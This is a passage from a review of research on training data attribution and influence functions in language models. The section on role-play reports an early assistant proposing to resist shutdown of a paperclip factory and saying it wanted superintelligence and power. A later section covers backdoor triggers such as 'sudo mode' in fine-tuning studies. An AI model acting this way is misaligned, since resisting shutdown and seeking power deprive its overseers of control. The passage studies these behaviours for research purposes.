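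The team also checked that the method could detect copying by testing it on six famous passages that the assistant could complete, including parts of the Gettysburg Address and *Hamlet* and the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. The top 100 texts for these queries all contained nearly identical passages. But in the assistant's ordinary answers, the team found no clear case of a copied sentence or of a paragraph that followed another's flow of ideas, even though they searched texts selected for shared wording, where copies should be easiest to find.

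The size of a score is a poor test of copying, though. The top text for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, while the top text for *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009 despite quoting the sentence exactly, probably because a model that already knows a sentence well gains little from another copy. Matching wording identifies memorization in these results. Low scores alone do not show that a model combined many sources to produce an answer.

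### Reversing the order of a fact

The scans also turned up an unexpected pattern. When the query was "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the top texts consistently mentioned the office before the name. This order might only have reflected how people usually write about Washington, so Grosse and colleagues invented a fact: the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They calculated how different versions of this sentence would affect the model's probability of completing the original with the right name.

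Rewording the sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came after the office. Without the name, the influence fell almost to zero. It also fell sharply when the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia". The remaining influence stayed the same when the team deleted the part about the presidency, so the model was responding to the unusual name and had learned nothing about who held the office. A second invented fact, that gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium, showed the same pattern.

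Order also mattered for translation. For a query that translated an English paragraph into Mandarin, most of the top 100 texts put the English first. One text scored 0.116 in that order and 0.030 with the languages swapped. The Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so the English added 0.096 when it came first and only 0.010 when it came second.

The team suggested that word order matters because a transformer starts processing the words it has read in its lower layers and works out its detailed prediction of the next word in its upper layers. When a training text mentions the presidency and then Washington, the lower layers represent the presidency and the upper layers learn to predict the name; the reverse order swaps these roles. The two sets of layers do not share weights, so a change to one does not directly update the other. Grosse and colleagues cautioned that full training might still connect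 the two directions through processes that influence functions miss.

### The Reversal Curse

The 2023 study did not train any model on reversed facts, but Berglund, Tong and colleagues did so at about the same time in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that linked a name to a description, such as the composer of a fictional piece of music. The name always came first in some facts and the description always came first in others, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the question followed the trained order, the 175-billion-parameter version answered correctly 50.0% of the time for name-first facts and 96.7% for description-first facts. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively.

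When tested on the reversed fact, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned even a weak version of it. More data, different model sizes and extra facts shown in both orders did not help. Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. That test is less direct, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

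Grosse said these experiments validated his team's hypothesis. They are good evidence for the word-order result because they involved actual training and because the two studies have different weaknesses. Berglund and colleagues used fine-tuning and artificial facts, while the influence study covered pretraining but relied on approximations and private models. However, the experiments confirmed an effect close to zero, so they do not show that the method's higher scores are the right size.

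Later research found ways to reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reported that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens, but that adding reversed text to the training helps. Lampinen and Chaudhry found in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) that fine-tuned models can sometimes reverse a fact that belongs to a larger structure of knowledge. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to the order of words in training, not to difficulty understanding inverse relations. In its controlled experiments, training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy almost equal. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) shows that even a one-layer transformer can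 learn to reverse facts with suitable additions to the training data.

Large models still have more trouble in the reverse direction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of 4 million responses from 13 models, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts. Models failed to recall stored facts more often when the facts were rare or the questions were reversed, but reasoning before answering helped them recall many of these facts.

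The idea that a model learns each direction separately has also held up fairly well. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained with methods that had improved their accuracy on reversed facts. Even these models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. This result is broadly consistent with the 2023 explanation but does not confirm its division between lower and upper layers.

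### Imitation or planning in role-play

The shutdown reply was one of three answers in which the early assistant seemed to play a misaligned AI. When a user asked it to plan paperclip production like a superintelligent agent, it proposed defending the factory against attempts to shut it down and continuing until resources ran out. When a user asked about its goals, it said it wanted to become superintelligent and gain power. For these two answers, the texts ranked most influential for the largest model were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse said that many of the top 20 texts for the paperclip answer discussed the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclip production at any cost.

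Grosse and colleagues interpret all three answers as imitation at an abstract level, because the sources shared themes with the answers but no near-identical sentences. They also found no influential texts about complex plans, which they might have expected if the model had worked out its answers by planning. They call this "weak evidence" against planning, though they state the conclusion more firmly in the paper's opening summary.

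Ranking individual texts by influence gives weak evidence of where an answer came from, because it favours specific sources over general skills. An essay about the paperclip maximizer can noticeably raise the probability of an answer about paperclips. An ability to plan might instead come from a huge number of recipes, strategy guides and project reports, each contributing very little. If 20 paperclip essays scored 0.075 each, their total would be 1.5. If a million texts that teach planning scored 0.00001 each, their total would be 10, so they would matter more, but none would rank near the top 20.

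The team acknowledged this possibility but argued, by Occam's razor, that imitation already explains the answers, so there is no need to assume planning as well. This is reasonable for short replies that closely follow a familiar theme, but changing the question is a more direct test. Grosse mentioned in the talk that asking about staplers instead of paperclips did not produce the same sort of answer. An assistant that derived its plan from the goal should treat the two products alike, so the difference favours imitation, although Grosse gave no figures for how often it appeared.

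## Later tests of whether influence scores predict retraining

Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF rather than against models retrained without the top-scoring texts. Retraining a model with 52 billion parameters takes too much compute, so later researchers used smaller models, removed texts in large groups, or studied fine-tuning, where retraining takes little compute.

### A negative result from fine-tuned models

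In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that the answer is mostly no. They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. For each test prompt, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was of the kind they expected. For a harmful answer, they expected a harmful example, and for a sentence expressing anger, another angry sentence. In a third task, they expected an example containing the same backdoor trigger, a phrase such as "sudo mode" that switches on harmful behaviour.

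They computed influence in three ways: with LiSSA, with a faster approximation called DataInf, and with the plain gradient product. For comparison, they used representation similarity, which picks the training example whose internal representation in the model is closest to that of the prompt. The results for Llama 2 show how often the top example was of the expected kind:

| Task | Influence methods | Representation similarity |
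|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of examples harmful | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 8% of examples harmful | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, five classes | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammatical changes, ten classes | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems, ten classes | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, one trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, five triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

The influence methods did no better than random picks, which would be right 8% of the time because 8% of the examples were harmful. For a request about insider trading, two of the methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

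Li and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the curvature matrix of such a model is close to zero in most directions. Damping then outweighs it, and the influence formula reduces to the plain gradient product. This fits the results, since LiSSA and the plain product scored almost the same. But training gradients point mainly in the few directions where the curvature is not zero, which weakens the argument. In the earlier two-parameter example, the damped inverse multiplied a gradient by 0.24 in the steep direction and by 5 in the flat one, and adding a million flat directions would not change the factor for the steep one.

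Another explanation is that fine-tuning has no clear end point. The parameters kept changing after the model's performance had settled, and the accuracy of the influence methods varied between checkpoints.

Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental explanation to be that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but the harmless fine-tuning barely changed how often the model complied with harmful requests, while the harmful fine-tuning raised compliance by 91 percentage points. This is a poor argument against influence functions. Two parameter changes of equal size can easily have different effects if their directions differ, and influence functions take direction into account by multiplying the parameter change by the query gradient.

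The criticism applies only partly to the 2023 study. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC or pretraining, and their main measure was whether an example had the right label, which favours any method that looks for similar examples. They also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, and representation similarity produced the better models for emotions and grammar. That result is harder to dismiss, though choosing a good training set is a different task from predicting the effect of removing a text. The results should discourage a developer who hopes to find the few fine-tuning examples that made an assistant harmful with influence functions, but they have much less bearing on what Grosse and colleagues found in pretraining data.

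### Following the path of training

Grosse co-authored three papers that address weaknesses of the 2023 method. Two appeared in May 2024 and the third in June 2025.

An influence function is calculated only from the finished model, while unrolled differentiation follows a text's effect through every later step of training. If a text pushes the parameters slightly at one step, the next step multiplies that push by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature at that point. Training therefore undoes the push in directions of high curvature and preserves it in directions of low curvature. The exact calculation has to store every intermediate state of the model, so it is infeasible for large networks.

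Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, made the idea affordable with a method called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Over a segment of K steps, a text's gradient along a direction with curvature σ is multiplied by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

This is close to 1/σ in steep directions and to ηK in flat ones. The ordinary formula behaves almost identically with a damping of 1/(ηK), so the damping, which researchers had chosen by hand, corresponds to the length of training.

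In the earlier example, a damping of 0.2 corresponds to 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Texts A and B then score 5.50 and 1.00, nearly the same as before. If the model trains for another 500 steps on different data with the same curvature, the second segment multiplies the earlier push by e^(−ηKσ), which is about two billionths in the steep direction and exactly 1 in the flat one. Text A's score falls to 5.00 and text B's falls to almost zero. An ordinary influence function cannot represent this kind of forgetting, which matters for any assistant that was pretrained and then fine-tuned.

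Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), now a standard measure. They trained models on 100 random subsets of the data, each often containing half of it. They added up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset and checked whether these totals ranked the subsets in the same order as the retrained models' actual results. With scores from a single trained model, SOURCE did better than EK-FAC influence functions on every task, but it needed up to six times as much computation. Its advantage was clearest for models that stopped training early and for image classifiers that learned one dataset after another. None of these two-stage tests involved language, and the largest model in the study had 120 million parameters. When only one example was removed, every method's correlation with retraining dropped sharply.

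### Storing the gradients

The second paper from May 2024, *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), made gradients small enough to store. A full gradient is as large as the model, so the 2023 search could not store gradients and had to recompute them for every new batch of queries. The paper's method, LoGra, compresses a layer's incoming activations and returning error signals before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, compressing each side to 64 numbers would leave 4,096 numbers to store instead of 4 million.

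Choe and colleagues tried LoGra on Llama 3 8B Instruct and a billion tokens of web text. It scored about 79,000 pairs of queries and training texts per second, compared with 12 for EK-FAC, and the stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. In retraining tests on two image classifiers and GPT-2, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC but more accurate than the other methods they tried.

With a model of eight billion parameters, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Choe and colleagues could judge the results only by reading them. For an answer about a product that manipulates dreams, the top-ranked text was a scientific article about inducing lucid dreams. Matches for the smaller Pythia model often had no visible connection to its answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct was fine-tuned as an assistant after pretraining, but the search covered only web text of the kind used in pretraining, and the calculation left out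 the effect of fine-tuning.

They also noticed that raw influence scores often favour outlier texts with very large gradients, so they divided each score by a measure of the text's influence on itself. The same problem may explain the chance-level results for Llama 2, since a few outliers could rank first for almost any prompt.

### Randomness between training runs

Training twice on the same data produces two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should predict how the data changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. On this view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", so its poor match with influence scores does not show that influence functions fail.

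Random variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing a text. If the removal shifts the average log-probability of an answer by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, detecting that shift at two standard errors would take about 80,000 runs with the text and 80,000 without it.

Comparing whole distributions also reveals effects that comparing averages would miss. In a small regression problem, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is completely flat. The proof does not require the loss to have a single minimum, so it removes one of the old objections to using the formula on neural networks. But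 their experiments were small and did not include language models.

*MAGIC* (2025) instead holds the random choices fixed, so that two models differ only because of their data. This is closer to what Grosse wanted to know about the shutdown reply, which came from one particular model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that the LDS averages over many models and cannot assess attribution for a single checkpoint. They also found that scores from models not trained on the data were still informative. A moderately good LDS is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified what a model learned. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) lists noise from retraining, noise from the attribution method and the limited number of subsets as sources of error in the LDS.

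### Removing groups of texts and retraining

The most direct test of EK-FAC on language models came in October 2026, in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* by Dai, Zhou and colleagues. They trained five models of about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement between "adults" and "themselves", and ranked every training sentence by its influence on the models' preference for correct sentences. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained each model from the same starting parameters with the same data order.

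For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy on new test sentences fell further than it did when random sentences of similar length and word frequency were removed, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by 0.3. Removing sentences picked by BM25, a search formula based on shared words, lowered accuracy less. The largest drops were generally on phenomena that the models had not learned well in the first place, so the consistency of the effect is more convincing than its size.

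This is good evidence that influence scores can identify groups of texts that matter, including texts with no obvious connection to the query. The removed sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random ones did, but they were several times as likely to share grammatical structure. Grosse and colleagues had found mostly shared wording in a model 12 times as large. The difference may arise because Dai and colleagues averaged their queries over hundreds of sentence pairs for each phenomenon, which would tend to cancel out matches on particular words.

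A month later, Sindlinger and colleagues found more mixed results. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without all the sentences that had a given property, then checked whether the removed sentences ranked highly for influence in the full model. When the property was the use of "there are" with quantifiers, up to 86% of the top ten sentences for their largest model had it. For reflexive pronouns, at most 30% did, while BM25 scored 100%.

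Many of the apparent misses were related sentences, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a query about "the boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues had excluded sentences with the property, and retraining showed that the remaining high-ranking sentences still mattered. Counting every such sentence as a mistake makes influence functions look worse than they are. The same caution applies to the label-matching tests on Llama 2 and Mistral.

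Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned both of the things it connects, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Retraining the model without the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, so even this test did not show where most of the knowledge came from. Sindlinger and colleagues also found that for some grammatical phenomena, the ranking worked only after they subtracted a sentence's influence on the incorrect alternative. The 2023 study measured influence on the model's answer alone.

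### The optimizer and the learning rate

Methods that follow the training path usually assume plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's updates and carries momentum from step to step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured what this mismatch costs. They left one example out of a single training step, replayed the rest of the run and compared the actual change with the predicted one. The rank correlations were:

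| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Accounting for the optimizer improved the predictions in every case, but they still got worse as the learning rate rose. They also got worse when more training followed the missing example, because every step adds a little error. Short fine-tuning runs with low learning rates are therefore the most favourable case, and text that a model read early in a long pretraining run is among the least favourable. These tests are also easier than predicting the result of ordinary retraining, since the example is missing from only one step and all the random choices stay the same.

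Deng et al. and Hong et al. both found that better approximations give better scores. These results fit better with the idea that Li et al.'s methods approximated influence badly than with the claim that the definition of influence is itself the main problem. However, neither study tested the tasks on which those methods failed.

### Disagreement between methods

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that covers selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased examples and tracing facts, found that no method was best on every task and that simple alternatives were sometimes good enough. Its results also depended on the design of the evaluation.

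Methods that perform similarly can still find different texts. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven models that they had fine-tuned with LoRA. Methods based on the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately well, but methods based on different kinds, such as gradients and shared words, ranked the training data very differently. Schoenegger and Roth measured only agreement, so their results do not show which ranking is right. The results do suggest that representation similarity, however well it matches labels, is not a low-compute substitute for influence estimates.

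Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) report a test that appears to contradict the grammar study in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They took one extra training step on the texts that each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of a generated sentence changed. On Wikipedia text, the probability changed by 8.9% with the top ten texts from TrackStar, a gradient-based method, by 8.8% with ten random texts, and by 57.0% with ten texts chosen by BM25.

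The queries probably explain part of the contrast, since shared words are a good guide to texts about a named person or place but a poor one to texts that teach grammar. TrackStar also leaves out the size of a text's gradient, so it can give high scores to texts that change the model very little in a single step. Berdoz and colleagues did not test EK-FAC.

### From pretraining to assistants

Grosse and colleagues described studying fine-tuned models as an important next step. These later studies cover parts of that problem, but none traced an assistant's answer back through fine-tuning to pretraining and then checked the result by retraining.

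Reinforcement learning, which could reward something like self-preservation, adds a difficulty because the model generates its own training examples, called rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tests whether gradients can identify the rollouts behind a behaviour. In one comparison of 882 pairs, a simple measure of how probable each rollout was under the model was right 72.4% of the time, while the gradient-based scores were right 65.2% to 72.1% of the time. After a correction for that probability, the gradient's direction and size were each informative in two of three training runs, though not the same two.
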